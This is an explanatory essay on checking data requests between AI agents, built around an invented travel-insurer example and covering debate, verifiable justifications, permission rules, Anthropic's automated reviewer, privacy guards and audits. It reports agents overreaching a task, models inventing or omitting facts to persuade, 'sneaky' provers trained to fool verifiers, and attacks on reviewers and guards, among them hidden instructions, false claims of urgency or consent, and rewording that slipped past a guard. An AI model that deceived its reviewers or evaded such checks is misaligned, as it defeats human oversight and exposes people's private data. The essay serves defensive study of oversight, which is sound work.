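Suppose the insurer's agent justifies its request with a pricing model that has 400 steps, each of which looks reasonable. The traveller's agent has good evidence that the result is wrong, so at least one step must be false, but checking a single step takes hours. If only one is false and the agent challenges a step at random, it has a 1 in 400 chance of picking the false one. A judge who sides with the insurer whenever the challenged step is correct will therefore almost always be wrong, but one who rejects all long arguments will also reject honest ones. The liar lost the game about primes because the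 opponent could always tell which half was wrong. The traveller's agent can't tell which step is wrong, so the lie is far easier to defend than to refute.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025 called prover-estimator debate. One agent, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a smaller claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover breaks that claim up in turn, and the debate continues until the dispute is simple enough for a person to judge.

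In the insurance example, the estimator could give every step a 99.5% probability of being right. Each estimate looks like agreement, but if errors are independent, the chance that all 400 steps are right is only about 13% (0.995⁴⁰⁰). To defend its conclusion, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are wrong. A dishonest prover can't identify which ones to challenge if it has built its argument so that even it can't locate the flaw.

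An honest insurer with a correct 400-step argument could run into the same trouble, so the proposal assumes that the honest side can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates for individual steps shift slightly. If such an argument exists, the honest agent can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the result as giving conditions under which step-by-step debates like this remain sound. It doesn't show that real arguments about insurance prices meet those conditions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments, along with good human input, among the things debate needs to make AI systems safe.

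In the experiments above, people judged much looser debates, in which the agents argued in ordinary language. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of such debates. A gate could respond more simply by counting length against the requester. If the insurer can't make its case in a few steps that the opposing agent can check, the request waits for an actuary.

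### What a debate can give away

A debate about private data can also disclose some of the data. The traveller's agent might argue that one year of prescriptions is enough because the heart medication hasn't changed since 2021. That objection is honest and relevant and may succeed, but if the insurer's agent can read it, the insurer learns much of what it wanted to know before the traveller has decided on the request.

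Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a related problem mathematically: there are usually many honest ways to win a debate, and an agent can choose one that also reveals something the judge did not need to know. They measure the leak as what the transcript reveals about a hidden fact beyond what the question already reveals. Even if each round reveals very little, the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In their model the information reaches the judge, whereas at a data gate the greater danger is that it reaches the requesting agent.

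The opposing agent could avoid the leak by working only from the request and the insurer's public documents, without seeing the prescriptions, but it would then miss objections that depend on the traveller's own history. It could instead see everything and send its objections only to the traveller. The insurer's agent could not then reply, but in Elasky and colleagues' experiments replies hardly ever changed the verdict.

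## Making the justification easier to check

An opposing agent can tell the traveller that the insurer's comparison ignores age, but the traveller cannot confirm this. Another approach is to base the justification on things the traveller or the traveller's software can check.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a path leads to the exit, a person who doubts it has to solve the maze to check, but they can trace a drawn path in seconds.

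Fok and Weld compared 29 published results on people who made decisions with an AI's advice and explanations. The person and the AI together did better than either did alone in all five cases where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people did as well without the explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, so the pattern may be less clear-cut than it looks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

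A bad justification doesn't prove that a data request is improper, just as another path through the maze may still exist when the AI's path runs into a wall. Proving that a path is the shortest is also harder than proving that it works. Fok and Weld expect that people choosing the nearest of three exits would need to see the best path to each one. Similarly, to support the insurer's claim that no lesser data would do, its agent would have to show what price it could offer with one year of prescriptions, or with a single yes-or-no answer, as well as with five years.

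Later work suggests that a checkable argument doesn't always help. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge an AI's answers to competition maths problems. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. The small drop could be chance, but the working didn't help much, even though mathematical working is about as checkable as text can be. The students could already judge most answers without it. AI judges that had to respond without first reasoning improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when shown the working. A justification seems to help most when it gives readers something they lack and can use, and the traveller can't use the insurer's statistics.

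Zhu and colleagues also tested rewritten justifications, but only on AI judges. Numbered steps, simpler language and more cautious wording did not reliably help the judges tell right answers from wrong ones. The judges did better when they were given outside information. When another model checked each factual claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text, scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgement.

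### Source passages instead of explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared AI explanations with source text as aids for checking facts. In the study, 162 members of the public checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages that search software picked by matching words, and a third had an AI's explanation of the answer. The catch rates and false rejection rates in the table are estimates derived from the published averages for acceptance and accuracy.

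| What people saw | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because the explanations made people accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. But an approval step exists to stop bad requests, so the difference between catching 40% and 81% of wrong answers matters a great deal.

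The researchers had told the explaining model to justify the answer whether or not it was right, as a requesting agent does. However, participants believed that "a different AI" was checking the answer, so they may have trusted that AI more than they would trust an insurer. The researchers also excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the material, though in ordinary use many people wouldn't open it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people inspect the sources an AI offers, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who rely more on the AI make more use of its explanations, while those who rely less make more use of the evidence. A gate should therefore show the passage in the prompt rather than behind a link.

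The health-records agent could do this for any claim about the insurer's published rules. Its software would fetch the document from the insurer's website, confirm that the quoted words appear there and show the paragraph around them. A match wouldn't rule out an exception on another page. The passages also seemed to help less than the full article when an answer summarised several parts of the text.

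A harder problem is that the insurer writes its own rules. In the earlier invented example, passing the check multiplied the odds that a request was proper by 9.5, but only because improper requests usually failed. An insurer that wants too much data can publish a rule requiring it, and its requests will then always pass. A quotation from a regulator's rules or the traveller's own policy documents would be better evidence that a request is proper.

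### Forms, credentials and proofs

A structured request replaces the written argument with a form that has separate fields for the purpose, each item of data, the recipient, how long the recipient will keep the data, and the least data the recipient needs for the task. Both software and people can compare these entries with a written policy. The students who had a one-page description to consult when reviewing access rights revoked about three quarters of the excessive ones. A form also makes missing information easy to see, but it doesn't ensure that the entries are true.

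A credential can show that a request comes from a licensed insurer, but not that the insurer needs the prescriptions. The regulator signs a short digital statement that the company with a given public key is licensed to sell travel insurance. When the insurer's agent asks for data, the health-records agent sends it a random number to sign with the matching private key. Only someone who has that key can produce a valid signature, so an impostor can't use a copied statement. The software should also check with the regulator that the licence is still valid.

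Machine-checked proofs can settle some questions about need. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is valid. Suppose the insurer publishes its pricing formula and says that the only medical fact in it is whether an applicant's heart medication changed at least twice in five years. Write *c*(*r*) for the yes or no answer that a record *r* gives to that question. The insurer could then prove that, for every trip *t* and any two records *r*₁ and *r*₂,

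if *c*(*r*₁) = *c*(*r*₂), then price(*t*, *r*₁) = price(*t*, *r*₂).

If two people who give the same answer and take the same trip always pay the same price, the full list of prescriptions can't make the quote more accurate than the single answer does, and the request for the list should fail.

The person still has to judge whether this is the right statement. A proof about last year's formula, or one that covers only applicants under 40, would pass the same check. Few travellers could read the formal version, but a consumer organisation could read it once on behalf of them all. Logic also can't establish facts about the world: a proof assistant could confirm that the insurer calculated its 2.3-fold difference correctly from a table of claims, but not that the table is genuine.

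### How requesters respond to checks

A requester who expects checks will write a different justification. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied this in a game between AI models, with no human judges. The sender is given 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and its goal is to make the receiver view some of them favourably. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can make only a few checks per game, and each one lowers its score. The sender loses points for each claim it makes, and loses further points if a check exposes a lie.

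The researchers then changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When the receiver couldn't check anything and claims were free, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender invented almost nothing but left out more of the unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with full checking and least accurate with none.

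This comparison covers only one pair of models, and people might respond differently to omissions, but it suggests that checks work best together with compulsory fields. Economic theory gives a reason to treat an empty field as a bad sign. If proof is cheap, an insurer that deletes data after a week will say so. One that deletes it after a month will then say so too, to avoid looking worse than it is, and eventually only the worst insurers have a reason to leave the field empty. The argument fails when proof is expensive, because an honest company may then leave the field empty to save money.

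The models that were best at persuading were mostly poor at judging, and vice versa. A company that chooses one model both to write its own requests and to review requests from others may therefore get a weak reviewer.

### Training models to write for weaker checkers

Developers can also train a model to make its reasoning easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first found that when they trained a model only to get school maths problems right, its solutions became long and strange. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

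The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did. They wanted the helpful prover to produce correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness), and the verifier to reject every wrong solution that any similar prover can write (soundness).

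Over the rounds of training, people got better and faster at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had checked solutions during training. By the end, people could check them about as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch in a pilot study that the researchers think may be flawed. A dishonest company could use the method to train a sneaky prover.

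The model trained to be easier to check solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee avoided most of it by using two models, one to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form that is easier to check. In their tests with smaller models, the solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with the translator, while a single model trained in the older way got 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also keeps the solver's answer when it is wrong, so the reader has to notice the error.

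Without such training, there is little reason to expect better models to write arguments that are easier to check. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the opening parts of 12 stronger models' reasoning and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, but the correlation was weak (−0.39), and Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the most accurate models, produced the reasoning that helped most. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, AI judges also found it harder to spot wrong answers from more accurate models.

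All of these experiments used problems with known answers. An insurer could train its agent this way on arithmetic, but we have no set of correct answers for whether a data request is justified. The insurer also gains nothing from making its weak requests easier to refuse.

### Asking the approver to think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by making people commit to a view before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such steps reduced overreliance on an AI more than simple explanations did. But people tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

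Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Before giving a final verdict, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

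The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts. It did significantly better than the "what if" group, but not significantly better than the control group. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, but when they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants reported about the same mental effort in every group. They rated the combination of both exercises most helpful, though it did not produce the best results.

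Making approvers give their own opinion first helps only to the extent that they know the subject. A traveller asked whether prescriptions predict emergency claims would be guessing. Asking what a travel insurer should need to know, before showing the request, would be more useful. In Wu and colleagues' permission study, participants refused unneeded data far more often when they recognised that the task didn't need them, and a list written in advance might help people notice the extra items. If the question takes 20 seconds, a professional approver with 300 requests a week would spend 100 minutes on it, and would probably soon start typing the same answer every time.

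### Maps of an argument

Layout can make an error easier to find without adding any information. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to find any wrong step in an AI's solutions to school maths problems. People who read ordinary text succeeded 73.5% of the time and took 65 seconds per problem. Those who could click through a diagram of the steps succeeded 85.6% of the time and took 58 seconds. Nine in ten of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, so participants had far more reason to keep looking than an approver who sees mostly proper requests. They also knew enough arithmetic to recognise a mistake when they reached it.

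*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes argument maps that people can change. A language model turns a text into a network of the kind used in formal argumentation theory, with each argument linked to its source. When someone adds an objection, a separate program recalculates the conclusion.

Under the theory's simplest rules, an argument stands unless another argument that still stands attacks it. Suppose the insurer's map contains the argument "release five years, because heart patients claim more often". The traveller's agent adds "those patients are older". Nothing attacks this objection yet, so the argument for the request no longer stands. The insurer's agent replies "the difference remains after correcting for age", which defeats the objection, and the argument for the request stands again. If the traveller then adds "the insurer hasn't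 shown those figures", it stops standing once more.

The example also shows that under these simple rules, whoever speaks last wins, however poor the argument. Some systems let users give arguments different strengths, but the traveller would have to know how strong they are. A map can usefully show that the whole request depends on one unpublished calculation, but it can't show whether the calculation is right. Vasileiou and colleagues present a vision and report no experiment, and they leave open whether correcting a map takes longer than deciding without one.

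### The insurer's request, rewritten

The table combines several of these methods in a new version of the insurer's request. All the details are invented.

| Field | What the insurer's agent enters | What the traveller or software can check | What still needs an expert or an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | company name and a licence credential from the regulator | software: the licence is genuine and current | whether the company protects its records |
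| Purpose | to price the three-week policy the traveller asked for | traveller: I asked for this quote | whether the company will also use the answer for something else |
| Data | yes or no: has your heart medication changed at least twice in five years? | traveller: the answer is correct, and no drug names leave the file | whether the answer predicts emergency claims after correcting for age |
| Reason | the passage in the insurer's published rules that asks every applicant this question | software: the passage exists; traveller: it covers this trip | whether the rule is reasonable |
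| Least data | a proof that the published price formula uses no other medical fact | software: the proof is valid | whether the proof covers the right statement, and whether the company really uses that formula |
| Retention | 30 days after the quote expires | traveller: I can accept 30 days | whether the company deletes the answer |
| Price | £85 for "no", £130 for "yes", £125 without an answer | traveller: the answer is worth this much to me | whether the prices are fair |

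The traveller can now answer every question in the third column in a minute or two, with some help from software. Much less now depends on the statistics, though they are no easier to judge. If the insurer is wrong about heart medication, the traveller will have disclosed one fact instead of five years of prescriptions.

The fourth column is still long, and most of it concerns what the company does after the release. No justification can prove in advance what the company will do, however clearly the agent writes it. An actuary or a regulator could examine the formula once for all customers, which would take far less work than asking each customer to judge it on a phone.

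The traveller can't keep the answer entirely private even by refusing to give it. People who would answer "no" have a good reason to say so, because it saves them £40, so the insurer can guess that most people who refuse would have answered "yes".

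## Gates compared with standing rules, automated reviewers and audits

The traveller still has to decide on the rewritten request when it arrives. The traveller could instead write a rule in advance, leave the decision to a model, or rely on an auditor to check releases afterwards. These choices change who, if anyone, has to understand the insurer's argument.

### Approval, review and rules in one experiment

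Yan compared three designs in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions over a scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. The day's goals required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the task authorised. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, post publicly that the user was travelling, and read private messages.

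One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model reviewed each action first, let 8 run and sent the other 10 to the participant. People in the third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

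| | Approve every action (34 people) | Model reviews first (44 people) | User writes rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst because people mostly didn't use them to make decisions in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let another 15 through automatically, and the "never" rules blocked 31. A person had therefore explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went through.

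A rule of "ask" only postpones the decision. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing that the task required. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". Those who chose "ask" couldn't have known what "never" would block when they wrote the rule, so it was reasonable to postpone the decision.

The gap between the designs was smaller for those two actions, reading bank transactions and reading private messages. The published counts imply that people blocked 65% of these actions when they approved every action, 58% when a model reviewed first and 49% when they used written rules.

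It is less clear why people who had written rules approved more of what they saw. Some of the difference comes from selection, because people who chose "never" were not prompted. A rough calculation suggests that selection doesn't explain all of it. People who were asked about every action approved 35% of the private-data requests. If the 10 who chose "never" would have refused at a prompt and the 2 who chose "allow" would have approved, selection alone would raise that to about 45%. The actual figure was 70%, though from only 23 people. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but the study can't test this.

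The 20-point gap between writing rules and approving everything remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between writing rules and model review did not. More than half of the rule-writing group joined after Yan had stopped assigning people at random, though the results were similar without them. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor indicator of how well a design protects them.

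Narrower rules might work better. "Never send medical records to an insurer, but answer yes-or-no questions about my health" settles more cases than a single rule about private information, but the software must then recognise which requests each rule covers. In a separate test, a language model sorted tools into categories by reading their descriptions, and "never" rules based on its labels missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. All the descriptions were honest, so the test did not cover dishonest requesters.

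### Why these people caught more than Anthropic's testers

In Yan's study, people who had to review every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved, so nobody needed technical knowledge to see what would happen. Nearly two in five actions were overreach, and people catch more of what they see often. Participants also made at most 18 decisions, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared.

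The two studies also measured different things. A participant could refuse a lounge pass because it seemed a waste of money, without noticing that it went beyond the task. Approving overreach also wasn't always a mistake from the user's point of view. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, 30 of the 34 people who saw every action agreed. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

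An approver at a real data gate would also face persuasive arguments, so they would probably block less than 60% of bad requests, but nobody has measured how much less.

### A reviewer that never reads the argument

Claude Code's automated reviewer is a language model that receives only what the user wrote and the actions the agent wants to take, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The software removes everything the agent says about those actions, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve them. It also removes the results of earlier actions, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. The reviewer was worse at catching overreach when Anthropic tried including this material.

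Many actions skip this review. A fixed list allows the agent to read and search files, and the agent may also edit files inside the user's project. All other actions go through two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the same material again in the second stage and reasons before deciding.

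The reviewer checks each action against more than twenty block rules, including rules against sending internal data outside, searching for login credentials, and sending data to a service the user never named. It then considers whether the user authorised the action. An action isn't authorised just because it relates to the user's goal, and anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

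Anthropic says the reviewer should never approve some actions, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. After an ordinary block, the agent learns the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return the user to manual approval, or stop the program if no user is present. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, which extends it well beyond programmers.

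When one agent gives work to another, the receiving agent treats the instructions as if a user had written them, so everything it does looks authorised. The design therefore has the reviewer check the task when the first agent hands it over, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the person asked for. The reviewer checks again when the work comes back, but then it only adds a warning.

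In the insurance example, such a reviewer would see that the traveller asked for a three-week policy and that the health-records agent is about to send five years of prescriptions to an insurer, but not the claim about heart patients. It could detect that the traveller hadn't mentioned medical records, but not whether an accurate price requires them. It would therefore have to block honest insurers along with dishonest ones, or refer the request to the traveller. The fixed list would also need changing, because it lets an agent read files freely. That makes sense in a programming project, but a data gate needs to control reading.

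### What the reviewer misses

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. If a data gate with the same error rates received 1,000 requests, 10 of them bad, the first stage alone would stop about 9 bad requests and 84 proper ones, so only one refusal in ten would be right. Both stages together would stop about 8 bad requests and 4 proper ones, so two refusals in three would be right. However, these error rates come from coding. They also rest on only 52 cases of overreach, so the true miss rate could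 plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A traveller's request for a quote could cause the same error, since it looks like permission to share whatever data the insurer says a quote requires.

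Outside testers have tried to defeat the reviewer. It missed 12% of the attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automated review. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without automated review, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

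Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even when they use the automated reviewer.

### When a machine does read the argument

An automated reviewer deciding whether the insurer needs the prescriptions would have to read the justification, and plausible explanations mislead models too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when the answer came with an ordinary justification. Their rejection of right answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%.

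These two changes offset each other, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and an operator who checked only accuracy would miss the damage. The explanations made the models more likely to accept any answer but did not clearly change how well they told correct answers from incorrect ones. Palod and colleagues found much the same with people judging exam answers.

Arguments written with special persuasion techniques had no more effect on average than plain justifications, so a requesting agent wouldn't need those techniques to sway a reviewer. Warning the models to be careful, or having them solve the problem first, gave limited protection, which varied by model. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. The models could inspect the images used in the task, but a reviewer at a data gate usually can't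 inspect the insurer's claims records, so it depends more on the text.

AI reviewers can also be talked into approving requests that they should refuse, as Smith, Guo and colleagues found in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026).

Models have more trouble still when no definite answer exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then rescored the proposals. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed clearly. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

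With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 also reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Deciding whether an insurer needs a record is more rule-bound than judging research, so a model might do better at it. But part of the decision, such as how much disclosure a given level of accuracy justifies, also has no agreed correct answer. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% of the time when the comparison was limited to confident judgements made after discussion. A company might likewise make its policy on data requests more consistent by having its experts discuss the difficult cases before writing it.

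### Guards and learned gates between agents

A model can also protect data by advising the agent that holds it. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, simulated conversations in which one agent held somebody's personal information, only some of which it should share, and another tried to obtain it. In one example, a subordinate asks an assistant for a manager's meeting time and ID number but is entitled only to the meeting time.

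The researchers compared three defences. A privacy prompt gave the holding agent fixed instructions at the start. A guard model read each outgoing message and allowed or blocked it. An instructor model read each incoming message and, before the holding agent replied, told it what it could share. The researchers used successful attacks to improve all three defences, then tested them in 100 new scenarios. They also attacked the defences again in the 15 training scenarios.

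| Defence | Private items protected, new scenarios | Proper items shared, new scenarios | Private items protected, renewed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 80.7% | 8.8% |
| Improved prompt | 85.1% | 82.7% | 55.1% |
| Trained guard | 83.6% | 69.0% | 50.3% |
| Trained instructor | 94.2% | 80.6% | 79.5% |

The guard reduced helpfulness because it blocked whole messages without identifying the problem. When a message contained both shareable and private items, the holding agent often kept rewriting and resending it until it gave up. An approval prompt that offers the traveller only "yes" or "no" has the same weakness. If the traveller chooses "no", the insurer's agent can't tell that a request for one year of prescriptions would have been acceptable.

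Before training, the defences often failed when an attacker pretended that a request was urgent or that the owner had already agreed, because the holding agents usually didn't verify such claims. Even after training, a small change could get past the guard, such as asking for an event's "title" instead of its "details". All the parties in these simulations were AI models, and another model decided what had leaked.

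*Ask on Demand* (2026) describes a gate that learns which requests between agents to approve. Several agents work on the same task separately, and one may ask to consult another's findings. The request must state what the agent needs, what it already knows and which decision depends on the answer. To train the gate, the researchers replayed the rest of a task several times with the request approved and several times with it denied. They labelled the request "approve" if approval improved the team's final result, or if the result was the same and approval saved computation.

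On a benchmark of tasks involving several apps, teams completed 62.8% of tasks with the trained gate and 56.7% when every request went through. The gate learned to judge whether information helps the team, but not whether the requester is entitled to it. If the insurer trained such a gate to make its prices more accurate, the gate might well approve the request for five years of prescriptions. The three-part request would still be worth copying, because it ties each item of data to a decision that an approver or auditor can examine.

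A model that predicts the owner's choices, like the one Wu and colleagues built, is closer to what a data gate needs, but it also learns the owner's bad habits.

### Limits on data flow, approved plans and audits

A fixed limit on data flow makes some releases impossible, whatever anyone argues. The software could give the travel agent only the traveller's age, the trip dates and a yes-or-no answer about heart medication, and keep the prescriptions in a store the agent can't open. The agent then can't hint at the prescriptions in conversation either, because it never sees them.

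Such a limit depends on the foresight of whoever sets it. If the traveller collapses abroad and a hospital's agent asks for the full medication list, the limit would block this urgent and proper request unless somebody had planned an exception. A rule or a person must then decide when each exception applies, and an attacker can pretend to be the hospital to get the list.

Approving a whole plan moves the traveller's decision to the start of the task. The plan might say that the agent will get quotes from three insurers and share only the age, dates and yes-or-no answer. The traveller can then think about what a quote should require before any insurer's agent can argue. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single prompts, which suggests that they give plans more attention.

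A specific plan would also help an automated reviewer. When Anthropic's reviewer failed, it was most often because it read too much into vague instructions, and an instruction like "send nothing else" is harder to misread. A plan that said only "deal with the insurers" would let the agent do almost anything. Even a specific plan can't cover every honest question from another company's agent, so the traveller will still have to decide on some requests.

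An audit takes place after the release, so an expert can examine a sample of requests without making anyone wait, and can see patterns of improper requests that no single traveller could. Suppose an auditor checks a random 5% of releases and recognises 80% of the improper ones. Each improper release then has a 4% chance of discovery. An insurer that improperly obtained 50 sets of records would have an 87% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.96⁵⁰).

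By the time of an audit, the insurer would hold 50 people's records. Those people would have to rely on deletion, which the auditor may be unable to confirm. Audits protect people mainly by deterring companies. If each set of records is worth £5 to the insurer and the chance of discovery is 4%, the fine for each discovery must be at least £125 to remove the expected profit. An audit can also measure how often a gate's approvers were right.

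The table compares the designs. The percentages come from different tasks, so they don't rank the designs against one another.

| Design | Who decides, and when | Information used | Measured catch rate | Burden | Typical failure | Can an error be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each request | owner or employee, on arrival | the prompt, perhaps with a justification | 60% of overreach (Yan); 14% of dangerous commands (Anthropic) | every request interrupts | approver doesn't read or can't check | a refusal can, a release can't |
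| Standing rules | owner, in advance | category of data or action | 40% of overreach (Yan) | four rules, then 10.9 prompts per 18 actions | "ask" returns the decision to the owner | owner can change the rule, not past releases |
| Model review with escalation | model, then owner | the task and the action | 54% of overreach (Yan) | 10 prompts per 18 actions | owner approves what the model flagged | a refusal can, a release can't |
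| Automated reviewer | model, just before the action | user's instructions and the action, not the agent's reasons | 83% of real overreach; 89% of dangerous commands (Anthropic) | few interruptions | takes a vague instruction for permission | agent can retry after a block; a release is final |
| Privacy instructor | model, before the holding agent replies | the conversation | 94% of private items; 80% under renewed attack (Wen and colleagues) | none for the owner | believes false claims | a release is final |
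| Fixed limit on data flow | designer or owner, in advance | type of data and recipient | none comparable | setting limits and exceptions | blocks unusual but proper requests | owner can loosen the limit |
| Approval of a plan | owner, before the task | the whole task | none for data requests | one decision per task | the plan is too vague | yes, until the agent acts on it |
| Audit | expert, after the release | records of many requests | depends on the sample | none for the owner | discovery comes too late | no, but it can prevent repeats |

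### Whether a person improves on the machine

Pairing a person with an AI in the hope that each will catch what the other misses has not, on average, worked well for decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

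Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used AI systems much weaker than current ones, but later results are similar. For instance, Recchia and colleagues' participants ended up no more accurate than GPT-4 alone.

In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven actions that went beyond the task, and people approved 46% of those prompts. Automatically blocking every flagged action would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 required actions. With people deciding, only 3% of required actions were lost. On average, each participant approved about 2.7 required actions that the model had flagged and 3.2 actions that went beyond the task.

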